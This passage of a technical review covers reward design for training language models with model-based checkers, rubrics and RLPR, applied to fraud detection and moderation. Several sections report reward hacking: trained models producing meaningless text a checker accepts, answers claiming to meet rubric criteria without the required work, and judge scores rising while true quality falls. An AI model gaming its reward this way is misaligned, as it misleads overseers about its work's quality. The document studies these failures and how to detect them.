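| RMB | 60.7% | 63.4% |
| RM-Bench | 59.3% | 60.9% |

The last four rows show agreement with the reference choices on general tests of judging. Without the format penalty, the model was easier to mislead and did worse on two of these tests, but better on the other two. Zhou and colleagues think the penalty kept the model reasoning before it chose. Another run gives this some support: when they first taught the model to choose without writing any reasons, and then trained it with the full reward, misleading features reversed 14.3% of its correct choices. They report a single figure for each setting, so differences between training runs could account for some of the mixed results.

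## Experiments that use a language model as the checker

Researchers often use a language model to check and reward free-form answers, because no program can check them. The model can compare an answer with a reference answer or grade it against a rubric. Another method, RLPR, needs no separate checker because it bases the reward on the probability that the model being trained gives to the reference answer. Nearly all the experiments come from mathematics, science and medicine, so their results may not apply to fraud.

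### Comparing an answer with a reference answer

Rule-based checkers reject many right answers, even in mathematics. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used ones on four mathematics datasets. Over 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they rejected 14% of right answers on average, because they often fail to recognise an answer written in another form, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". On general science questions, one checker rejected 53% of the right answers.

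Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, replaced the rules with a language model. It reads the question $x$, the reference answer $a$ and the last line $y_{\text{last}}$ of the response, and outputs 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. That output can serve as the reward. A "soft" version instead uses the probability that the checker $\pi_\phi$ gives to the output 1:

$$r = \pi_\phi(1 \mid x, a, y_{\text{last}})$$

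An answer that the checker considers 70% likely to match then earns 0.7.

Su and colleagues tested a language model as the checker on school mathematics and on college exam questions in 48 subjects, after removing the multiple-choice options. Their baseline was a rule that searches the response for the reference answer. Training with this rule raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 43.4% to 57.2% in mathematics, but only from 15.0% to 24.2% on the exam questions. They report that soft rewards worked better than rules, especially for unstructured answers, and that their trained models outscored Qwen2.5-72B, a general model ten times as large.

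GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B nearly always agreed on whether an answer matched the reference. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was above 0.86 in both subject areas. Two models can make the same mistake, but Huang and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with two human annotators on 1,000 answers and found a kappa of 0.93, so large models seem good at this narrow task. The accuracy figures from Su and colleagues are less independent, because Qwen2.5-72B both graded the final answers and produced the 160,000 judgements used to train their smaller checker.

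Small checkers accept more wrong answers. Huang and colleagues gave models of up to 7 billion parameters the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Between 10% and 34% of the answers the models accepted were wrong, depending on the model. Training with a small model that reviewed only the rule-based checker's rejections still raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks to 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the rules alone.

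### RLPR: the probability of the reference answer

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, start from the idea that good reasoning should make the right answer more likely. They take a rollout, keep its reasoning, and replace its final answer with the reference answer $y^*$. The trained model then computes a probability $p_i$ for each token of $y^*$, and the reward starts from the average:

$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{i \in y^*} p_i$$

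Some reference answers are easy to guess without any reasoning. To allow for this, Yu and colleagues compute the same average $r'$ with the reasoning left out, and pay only for the improvement:

$$\hat{r} = \min(\max(r - r',\,0),\,1)$$

Averaging the probabilities matters because it keeps one unlikely token from changing the reward too much. Suppose a three-token reference has probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one rollout, and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The averages are close, at 0.54 and 0.55, but the geometric means, which are based on the product, are 0.18 and 0.32. When Yu and colleagues used the product-based reward, accuracy fell by about 22 points on each of two benchmarks. Leaving out $r'$ lowered accuracy by only two to three points.

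Subtracting $r'$ alone would have no effect, because $r'$ is the same for every rollout of a prompt and GRPO already subtracts the group mean. The lower limit of zero does have an effect, because it gives the same reward to every rollout whose reasoning makes the reference less likely.

The table shows average accuracy on seven reasoning benchmarks. General Reasoner uses a separately trained checker with 1.5 billion parameters.

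| | Gemma2-2B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 19.9% | 35.6% | 40.9% |
| Rule-based reward | 25.3% | 38.5% | 52.6% |
| General Reasoner | – | – | 52.0% |
| RLPR | 26.0% | 42.3% | 53.6% |

RLPR had the highest average for all three models, but its lead over the rule-based reward was clear only for Llama. People also labelled sampled answers to 100 questions, half mathematical and half general, as right or wrong. On the general questions, the rule-based reward ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a wrong one 61% of the time, compared with 69% for General Reasoner's checker. RLPR's reward did clearly better than both.

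### Adding up a rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a rubric for each question, usually from a reference answer. A judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, with $c_j = 1$ for yes and 0 for no, and a program adds the weights $w_j$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

One question concerns a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria:

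- Essential (weight 1.0 each): apply the formula, and recommend about 150.
- Important (0.7 each): justify the partial correction, show the calculation with the adjusted dose, and use the patient's data.
- Optional (0.3): interpret the base deficit, a measure of the acidosis.
- Pitfall (0.9): warn about correcting too quickly.

The weights add up to 5.3. An answer that recommends the full 780, five times the recommended dose, can still meet the criteria for the formula, the patient's data and the base deficit. It then earns 2.0/5.3, or 0.38. The score is a weighted sum, so failing one criterion, even an essential one, does not reduce it to zero.

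Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with both methods and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The results below are for the single-rating method, on 1,000 conversations held back from training.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
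| Judge's rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

A rubric written from a reference answer did about as well as one written by physicians. Most of the improvement over the plain rating came from giving the judge something specific to look for, and a reference answer alone provided much of that. Removing the importance labels changed the score only slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. One generic list of criteria for every question worked less well than separate rubrics, so a fraud team that writes one list for all its orders may see the same problem.

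GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and also scored the models in the main comparison. If the trained models had learned to exploit its mistakes, their scores would have risen even if their answers had not improved.

### Why the scores must vary within a group

GRPO needs rewards that differ within a group of answers, and a rubric that gives credit only when every criterion is met may not produce them. If six answers each meet between 10 and 17 of 18 criteria, that rubric gives them all zero, while a weighted sum of the criteria ranks them.

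Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, built their rewards around this requirement. Let $s$ be the share of positive points that an answer earns, and $v$ the share of negative points it incurs, for example by giving unsafe advice. Their "hybrid" reward is

$$r = \max(0,\; 15s - 4.5v) + 5\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{perfect answer}]$$

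The first part gives partial credit, and the second adds a bonus for meeting every positive criterion without incurring a negative one. Their "complexity" reward also depends on the number of criteria $n$:

$$r = 20\,\hat{s}^{\,1.2}\left(1 + 0.2\,\frac{\ln(1+n)}{\ln 26}\right), \qquad \hat{s} = \max(0,\; s - 0.5v)$$

They first trained Qwen3-14B on written examples, then used GRPO with six answers per question. They tested it on 500 heart-related HealthBench questions.

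| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 36.2% |
| GRPO, weighted sum from *Rubrics as Rewards* | 39.6% |
| GRPO, single rating from *Rubrics as Rewards* | 41.2% |
| GRPO, hybrid reward | 49.8% |
| GRPO, complexity reward | 50.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model | 50.8% |

Under Ahmadi and colleagues' formula, the bonus for long rubrics can't make difficult questions count for more. All six answers to a question share one rubric, so the bonus cancels in GRPO, just as a cost weight does. Ahmadi and colleagues credit the bonus with part of the gain because they think it should give difficult questions more weight.

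The exponent of 1.2 also has little effect. For six answers scoring 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, it raises the best answer's advantage from 1.55 to 1.57. Scores from the ordinary weighted sum also vary within a group, so variance alone doesn't explain a ten-point gap. The handling of negative criteria, the different weights or chance differences between runs may explain it better.

The gain over the starting model is also hard to interpret because it includes the effect of the written examples, and because GPT-OSS-120B was the judge in both training and testing. The F1 scores, which rose from 0.532 to 0.668, add no information because they can be calculated exactly from the accuracies.

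One clinician, who co-authored the study, reviewed 56 answers from the model trained with the complexity reward. She judged 61% clinically acceptable and only one unsafe, but rated eight as posing a risk of serious or life-threatening harm if someone acted on them without further clinical input. She did not rate answers from the untrained model, so we can't tell from the review whether training made the advice better or worse.

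Scores can also stop varying because they reach the maximum. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that, late in one training run, all eight answers received full rubric credit in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric could no longer rank them. By then, the model's answers increasingly stated that they met the criteria, even when the required derivation or explanation was missing.

### How training finds a checker's mistakes

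A checker can be accurate on ordinary answers and still fail in training, because training produces more of whatever the checker rewards. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a checker with 1.5 billion parameters to recognise right answers. On a fixed test set, fine-tuning raised the share of right answers it accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were right from 68% to 73%.

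The fine-tuned checker then served as the second opinion in training. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell, because the model had learned to produce meaningless text that the checker accepted. The model's best benchmark average was 55.6%, compared with 57.3% for a model trained with the checker as it was before fine-tuning.

Most of the checkers that Huang and colleagues tested write out some reasoning before they decide, and a misleading answer can distort that reasoning. xVerify, a checker trained to give only a decision, almost never accepted their trick answers. When they trained a model with it, its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Size was a less reliable protection, since Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of the trick answers on average but a version of the same size specialised in mathematics accepted 12.0%.

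Rubric judges usually fail less obviously. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases (such as a preference for long answers), and $\varepsilon$ is noise. In these terms, reward hacking means that training raises $B$ while $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls.

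Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this over whole training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit and counted a credit as wrong if three leading models from different companies all rejected it.

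| Training judge | Criteria wrongly credited before training (medicine, science) | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3%, 19.8% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8%, 5.5% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A test on the untrained model's medical answers would have shown that GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, wrongly credited about one criterion in ten. By the end of training, about two in three of the new credits it gave were wrong. HealthBench scores, which don't depend on either judge, peaked at step 200 when GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training, and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, they kept rising.

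Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly awarded credits by cause. In 36%, a criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the response had not stated. In the other 29%, the response covered the right topic but not the specific point. The strong judge made about one-seventh as many such mistakes, in nearly the same proportions across the three causes.

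They also found a way to detect the problem without the expensive panel. They showed the trained model the rubric, sampled its answers, and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. Its correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of them. The training judge's own score kept rising almost to the end, so it didn't indicate when to stop training.

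### When the rubric itself is the problem

A better judge can't correct a rubric that leaves out something important. Even with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that models judging with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while models judging without it preferred the untrained model's. After training, the answers were more complete and mentioned more of the required points, but they were less factually correct, relevant and concise.

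*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar split in medical consultations. Training with a weighted-sum reward raised coverage of the required content by five points on physicians' criteria, but appropriateness fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting value. This happened in every repeated run and at both model sizes. When comparing answers without a rubric, one independent judge preferred the untrained model about two times out of three, and another preferred it nearly every time.

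The bicarbonate rubric suggests how this happens. Most of its criteria give credit for including something, and only one guards against a dangerous recommendation, so a model can usually raise its score by adding material. The judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model even though the trained model gave fuller answers. Since judges tend to favour longer answers, this makes the results more convincing.

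Most of these studies use another language model as the standard, so it matters how often people agree with it. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their three panel models with human graders and found F1 scores of 79% to 81%, about the level at which people agree with each other on similar tasks. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sampled answers from step 20 to step 200 of training, and two of its authors marked 664 rubric items by hand. The training judge agreed with them on 89.3% (a kappa of 0.76). That is reassuring for a small judge, but the figure combines all the checkpoints, so it can't show whether agreement fell during training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, disagreement between two judges grew: the judge from the training family passed answers that an independent judge failed on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training and nearly half after.

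*Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge with a stronger one every 20 steps, and argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't explain scores that move in opposite directions. This is true if the bias adds the same amount to every answer's score. But if the stronger judge gives lower scores to a style that the model adopts during training, its scores can fall without any loss of quality. Some human ratings are therefore still necessary at several stages of training.

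### What carries over to fraud

The reference answer for a fraud verdict is the recorded label. A program can compare the verdict with the label, so a language model would only help to read badly formatted verdicts. A language model could also compare a whole explanation with one written by an investigator, but investigators would first have to write thousands of explanations, which is the expense that Lin and colleagues wanted to avoid.

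RLPR looks more promising at first, because its rewards differ even when all the rollouts reach the same verdict. If all eight rollouts approve an order labelled fraudulent, the one whose reasoning leaves the most doubt about approval can still earn more than the others, so the model can learn from the mistake.

However, RLPR was designed for questions with an answer that reasoning can reach. Suppose that 10% of a set of similar orders are fraudulent, and that without reasoning the model correctly gives "fraudulent" a probability of 10%. The expected rewards, before any standardisation, are:

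- Reasoning that leaves the probability at 10% earns nothing.
- Reasoning that makes the model certain of "legitimate" gains 0.1 on 90% of the orders, for an average of 0.09.
- Reasoning that makes it certain of "fraudulent" gains 0.9 on 10% of the orders, which is also 0.09.

RLPR sets negative rewards to zero, so a model that claims unwarranted certainty gets no penalty when its verdict is wrong. On orders like these, RLPR rewards a persuasive argument for either verdict more than an honest statement of the odds.

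A rubric can reward a good explanation without rewarding the right verdict. For the Bay Shore order, a rubric might give credit for mentioning the three cancelled orders, the change of card and the matching location. An explanation that mentions all of these would get the same score whether the model approved or blocked the order. Judges could also make their usual mistakes, such as giving credit for the cancelled orders when the explanation only refers vaguely to "a troubling order history".

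The designer could ask the judge whether the verdict is right, but the judge sees only the order record, which isn't enough to tell. In Lin and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 flagged fraudulent orders only 1.4 percentage points more often than honest ones. If it rewarded verdicts that matched its own opinion, on an equal mix of fraudulent and honest orders, a right verdict would receive on average only 0.014 more reward than a wrong one, compared with 1 more under perfect labels. A model trained on such rewards would mostly learn GPT-4.1's opinions.

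The rubric therefore has to supplement the label. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study in which combining verifiable and rubric rewards worked better than using either alone. But that study used verifiable rewards for questions with fixed answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. On fraud cases, both rewards would apply to the same answer, and they can conflict. If all eight rollouts approve a fraudulent order, they all get an accuracy reward of zero and differ only in their rubric scores. The update then reinforces the argument for approval that scored highest on the rubric.

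A rubric also needs criteria that experts agree on. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated answers about business decisions, and the average rank correlation between two experts was only 0.158, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A language model agreed with the experts' average much more than the experts agreed with each other. A fraud team that checked its judge only against an average could miss disagreement among the experts.

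Investigators may agree more than managers do, since many of their criteria refer to facts in a record. But their agreement would not show that the criteria help detect fraud. Lin and colleagues' models did badly when the prompt listed warning signs chosen by the company's own experts, although that test also shortened the answers. Before training with a rubric, a company could have several investigators independently mark the same explanations, and check whether orders with higher-scoring explanations also have more accurate verdicts. It would need to repeat the marking during training, because a judge that agrees with investigators at the start may stop doing so within a few hundred steps.

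## Experiments that add rewards for length and reasoning quality

Meta, the Chinese video platform Kuaishou and the American bank Capital One have all trained content moderation models with rewards for the reasoning as well as the verdict. In moderation, unlike in fraud detection, the post and the policy usually contain enough information to reach the right verdict.

### How Meta's explanations shrank

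Liu and colleagues trained Qwen models on three moderation tasks from Meta's products. Each prompt contains a post, details of the account and the relevant policy, and the model works through the policy before giving its verdict. Labels were scarce because new expert reviewers need about two months of training and then produce only a few hundred labels a week. Models trained with reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched models trained by imitation on tens of thousands.

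With the accuracy reward alone, the verdicts soon stopped improving and the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Late in training, the model wrote a brief or empty explanation followed by "True" or "False". Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, although a short explanation gets no more reward than a long one with the same verdict. The reward did nothing to preserve the explanations, and the training had no KL penalty.

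The measured rate of factual errors fell as the explanations got shorter, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the models making fewer claims. If an explanation contains ten claims, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, it has a 40% chance of containing at least one error. With two claims, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, that falls to 19%, even though each claim is twice as likely to be wrong. An empty explanation would get a perfect score on this measure. Counting errors per claim and checking how many of the relevant facts each explanation includes would avoid this problem.

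The models failed in different ways depending on how training began. When Liu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, it increasingly ignored instructions and wrote unstructured or off-topic text. When they first trained it on written examples, it kept a coherent structure but made more factual errors, giving plausible reasons that the policy did not support. Length may explain part of this difference too, since a model that keeps its structure probably makes more claims. Well-structured explanations with false content are more dangerous for a fraud team because a reviewer is less likely to notice the errors.

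### The four-part reward

Liu and colleagues then combined four rewards with equal weights:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{fmt}} + R_{\text{len}} + R_{\text{rub}}\right)$$

The accuracy and format rewards work as before. The length reward encourages explanations within a target length range, to stop them from collapsing. For the rubric reward, a language model or a human annotator gives each explanation a single score for its reasoning, based for example on whether it correctly compares two profile pictures.

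The table shows the results on one task, with the reported intervals for F1 in brackets.

| Model | Rewards | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Accuracy, format | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) |
| Qwen3 8B | Accuracy, format, length | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) |
| Qwen3 8B | All four | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Accuracy, format | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
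| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Accuracy, format, length | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | All four | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

The rubric reward raised F1 in both models, while the length reward helped only Qwen2.5-VL, so longer explanations alone are not enough. All the F1 intervals for each model overlap, so chance could explain some of these differences. Overlap doesn't rule out a real gain, and comparing the models' verdicts post by post would have been a more sensitive test. Both models improved by a similar amount overall, which makes a real gain more likely.

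Under the four-part reward, this experiment measured the verdicts but not the factual error rate per claim in the explanations. Liu and colleagues report that the reasoning became more detailed and that the rubric score kept rising after the accuracy reward had levelled off. But Mahmoud and colleagues found that a training judge's score can keep rising while quality falls.

With equal weights, a wrong verdict can also earn more than a right one. A wrong verdict earns 0.75 if the response has the right format, a suitable length and a perfect rubric score, while a right verdict in the right format earns 0.5 if the explanation is very short and meets none of the rubric.

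### Scores that cluster near 0 and 1

A platform often needs a score for each post as well as a verdict, so it can choose a cut-off and act only on the clearest violations. Liu and colleagues used the probability that the model assigns to the label at the end of its answer. The explanation before the label usually contains the conclusion already, so this probability is close to 0 or 1 even for a borderline post.

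They measured the effect with recall at 90% precision, which is the largest share of violations a system can catch while at least 90% of the posts it flags are violations. Suppose there are 100 violations, and the model gives almost the same top score to 100 posts, of which 85 are violations. Flagging them all gives 85% precision, and no cut-off can separate the likelier violations from the less likely ones, so recall at 90% precision is close to zero. If the model instead scored 60 of those posts higher than the rest, and 57 of the 60 were violations, the platform could flag only those 60 and catch 57% of all violations at 95% precision.

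One remedy is to sample several explanations for the same post and average the scores. For a prompt $q$, explanations $r$ and label $y$, this estimates

$$P(y \mid q) = \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[P(y \mid r, q)\right]$$

If seven out of ten explanations conclude that a post breaks the policy, the average is about 0.7. On one task, averaging four explanations raised recall at 90% precision by 0.05 over a single answer without random sampling, and averaging 32 did no better. But a single randomly sampled explanation gained 0.03, the same as averaging eight, so averaging itself contributed little, if anything.

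Averaging sampled verdicts may help less after reinforcement learning, because the training makes the verdicts agree. Before training, at least half the verdicts were right on 72% of posts with one sample and 77% with 32. After training, the figures were 82% and 83%. The average measures how often the model reaches a given verdict, which can differ greatly from the chance that the verdict is right.

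In the other remedy, the model gives a first decision, answers specific questions (such as whether the post contains a link), and then gives a final decision. On another task, this raised recall at 90% precision from 0.05 to 0.59. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all cut-offs, rose from 0.77 to 0.89. The area better reflects the overall improvement, because a small change in how the model ranks its top-scoring posts can greatly change recall at a fixed precision. Liu and colleagues describe the new scores as better calibrated, but they show only that the scores are less extreme.

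### Training on 61 examples

Liu and colleagues had Qwen3 8B judge each training example six times, then trained it on different subsets of the examples to find out which labels were worth collecting.

| Training examples | Number | F1 | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| All except those the model always got wrong | 601 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Those it always got right | 566 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
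| Those on which its verdicts disagreed | 61 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

(The subset sizes don't add up. The number of examples that the model always got right should probably be 540.)

The 61 examples on which the verdicts disagreed worked as well as the full set. This fits how GRPO learns, since a group with identical rewards produces no update. Liu and colleagues also say that removing the examples the model always got wrong improved performance, but F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.86.

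A fraud team could use the same method to decide which orders to investigate in depth. But it should be careful about discarding orders that the model always gets wrong, because some will have wrong labels and others will involve new kinds of fraud that the model most needs to learn.

The F1 of 0.87 is also much higher than the 0.49 to 0.61 in the reward experiment, although both experiments used Qwen3 8B on the same task. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. Training settings could account for some of it, since increasing the batch size from 128 to 1,024 on this task raised recall at 90% precision from 0.18 to 0.81.

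### Kuaishou's critic

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *BLM-Guard*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to moderate short video advertisements. The model identifies a risk scenario, such as misleading marketing, and a type of violation, such as exaggerated income. It first learned from reasoning that a larger model had written, and then trained with GRPO on the sum of three rewards:

$$r = r_{\text{rule}} + r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{critique}}$$

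The rule reward is 1 if the scenario and type are both right, 0.5 if only the scenario is right, and 0 otherwise. The format reward is 1 if the response uses the required tags. For the critique reward, another model reads the explanation, the correct labels and the moderation guidelines. It then writes weighted principles, such as whether the causal argument is clear, and scores the response on each one.

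| Training | Strict accuracy | F1 | Reasoning consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.783 | 0.867 | 0.776 |
| Plus rule-based rewards | 0.801 | 0.894 | 0.781 |
| Plus critique reward | 0.914 | 0.969 | 0.845 |

The critique reward raised strict accuracy, which requires both the scenario and the type to be right, by 11 points, compared with less than two for the rule-based rewards. The gap is surprising because the rule reward already used the same labels. The choice of training data may explain it. Yang and colleagues deliberately included examples that the model had failed in all four attempts, and they skipped groups in which every rollout earned the same reward. With the rule reward, many groups on these examples would have been skipped. The critic can give different scores to failed answers, so more groups produce an update.

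This may also explain why Kuaishou sought out examples that the model always got wrong, while Meta did well without them. The model can learn from such examples only if the reward differs between its wrong answers.

Yang and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals, and they used GPT-4o to score the consistency of the reasoning. They call both this evaluator and the training critic the "guide model", so GPT-4o may have been both. The critic also writes new principles for each response. If two responses to the same advertisement get different principles, GRPO compares scores that measure different things.

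### Adding against multiplying

Meta and Kuaishou added the reasoning score to the other rewards. Multiplying it by the correctness reward creates different incentives. For example, suppose a group of four rollouts assesses an order labelled "fraudulent". The correctness reward is 1 or 0, and a judge scores the reasoning from 0 to 1. The advantages are in brackets.

| Rollout | Reasoning score | Added | Multiplied |
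|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, well argued | 0.9 | 1.9 (+1.39) | 0.9 (+1.69) |
| Right verdict, poorly argued | 0.2 | 1.2 (+0.25) | 0.2 (−0.20) |
| Wrong verdict, well argued | 0.9 | 0.9 (−0.25) | 0 (−0.74) |
| Wrong verdict, poorly argued | 0.2 | 0.2 (−1.39) | 0 (−0.74) |

The well-argued wrong verdict gets a reward of 0.9, nearly half of the maximum, under addition and zero under multiplication. A drawback of multiplication is that the poorly argued right verdict now gets a negative advantage.

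When every verdict in the group is wrong, addition still reinforces the arguments with higher scores, as it does with any rubric reward added to an accuracy reward. If two arguments score 0.9 and two score 0.2, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for right and wrong verdicts in an evenly split group. With multiplication, all four rewards are zero and the group produces no update.

However, a verdict can be wrong even when the reasoning is sound. If 10% of similar orders are fraudulent, a careful explanation that concludes "legitimate" will be wrong for one in ten of them. Addition still rewards the explanation on those orders, but multiplication does not. If the label is wrong, multiplication gives no reward for sound reasons that support the true verdict and rewards convincing reasons for the false one. Multiplication therefore suits moderation better, because a wrong verdict there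 usually means that the model misread the post or the policy.

### Capital One's multiplier

In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Capital One multiplied rewards together. Their models check a user's message against a list of policies and give a verdict on each. To save time, a model can choose which policies to reason about and which to answer directly.

When the model reasons about a policy, the system also samples a verdict without reasoning for comparison. The base reward depends on whether reasoning changed the outcome. A judge, GPT-OSS-120B, then scores the reasoning, and the system converts its score $Q$ into a multiplier:

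$$m(Q) = 1 + \frac{Q-3}{4}$$

The multiplier $m(Q)$ is 0.5 for a score of 1 and 1.5 for a score of 5. When the verdict is right but reasoning was unnecessary, the system caps the multiplier at 1, so the model can't get a larger reward by writing good explanations it didn't need. When the verdict is wrong, the system multiplies the penalty by $2 - m(Q)$ or 1, whichever is larger.

| Outcome | Base reward | Best reasoning | Worst reasoning |
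|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning corrected a wrong verdict | +1.5 | +2.25 | +0.75 |
| Right either way, hard case | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Right either way, easy case | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Wrong either way | −0.75 | −0.75 | −1.125 |
| Reasoning spoiled a right verdict | −1.25 | −1.25 | −1.875 |
| Right without reasoning | +1.0 | – | – |
| Wrong without reasoning | −0.5 | – | – |

A good argument therefore never reduces the penalty for a wrong verdict, but a bad one increases it. Because GRPO compares rollouts with each other, this works much like a reward for good arguments. If reasoning leads every rollout to the wrong verdict, one with excellent reasoning gets −1.25 and one with terrible reasoning gets −1.875. The update then reinforces the better argument for the wrong verdict, just as it would if the rewards were added. The rule limits the problem, because quality above the midpoint brings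 no further advantage. Giving every wrong verdict the same penalty would remove the problem.

Kazemi Rad and colleagues tested the comparison with unreasoned verdicts and the quality multiplier separately on Gemma4-E4B, a small open model.

| Comparison with unreasoned verdict | Quality multiplier | F1 | Share of policies reasoned about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 80.0 | 37% |
| Yes | No | 78.1 | 25% |
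| No | Yes | about 80 | about 100% |
| No | No | about 80 | about 100% |

The comparison stopped the model from reasoning about every policy. Adding the quality multiplier then raised F1 by about two points, but the model also reasoned about 50% more policies, which may account for the gain. When the model reasoned about every policy, the multiplier made little difference to F1. The test didn't include an additive version, so the case for multiplying rests on the incentives rather than on measured results.

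Reasoning also helped less than the extra computation might suggest. Late in training, it corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of the cases where Gemma used it, and overturned a correct one in about 17%. For a second model, Nemotron-Nano-4B, the figures were 20% and 18%. The test messages came from the same synthetic process as the training data, which Kazemi Rad and colleagues list as a limitation. One human annotator checked GPT-OSS-120B on 82 explanations and agreed with it 85% to 93% of the time, depending on the criterion. But that check used the rubric for preparing the data, so it doesn't show how the judge performed as a reward during training.

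### Normalising each reward separately

Capital One's system also calculates a separate advantage for each reward before adding them together. The method comes from Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a study from the chip company NVIDIA. For rewards $s$ with weights $w_s$, it calculates

$$A_i = \sum_s w_s\,\frac{r_i^{(s)} - \operatorname{mean}(r^{(s)})}{\operatorname{std}(r^{(s)})}$$

and then rescales the results across the whole batch.

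Suppose there are two rewards and two rollouts, and one rollout earns neither reward. Standard GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 whether the other rollout earns one reward or both. Normalising each reward separately changes these to −2 and +2 when the other rollout earns both, so earning both rewards counts for more.

This doesn't restore the cost weights that GRPO cancels, because the algorithm still divides the accuracy reward by its standard deviation.

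Separate normalisation can also magnify trivial differences. Suppose three of eight rollouts have the right verdict, and all eight have the same reasoning score except one wrong rollout, which scores 0.01 higher. If the designer adds the two rewards before normalising, that rollout's advantage rises only from −0.77 to −0.76. If the algorithm normalises them separately with equal weights, its total advantage before batch rescaling is +1.87, compared with +0.91 for each rollout with the right verdict. Capital One's system avoids this problem for reasoning quality by making the reasoning score part of the correctness reward.

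Liu, Dong and colleagues compared the methods on a task where a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to call software tools correctly. Normalising each reward separately raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. GRPO without division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy, and none of its answers had the right format. A team that removes the division for the sake of cost weights or calibration should therefore check that the model still learns the smaller rewards.

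They also tested when to give a reward for keeping mathematics answers under 4,000 tokens. Models quickly learned to meet the limit, but this initially reduced their accuracy. Halving the weight on length hardly changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With separate normalisation, this raised accuracy on the AIME competition from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. On four other mathematics sets, accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +1.9 points. This is direct evidence for making a secondary reward conditional on a correct answer, but answer keys in mathematics are much more reliable than fraud labels.

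### Do rewards for reasoning invite hacking?

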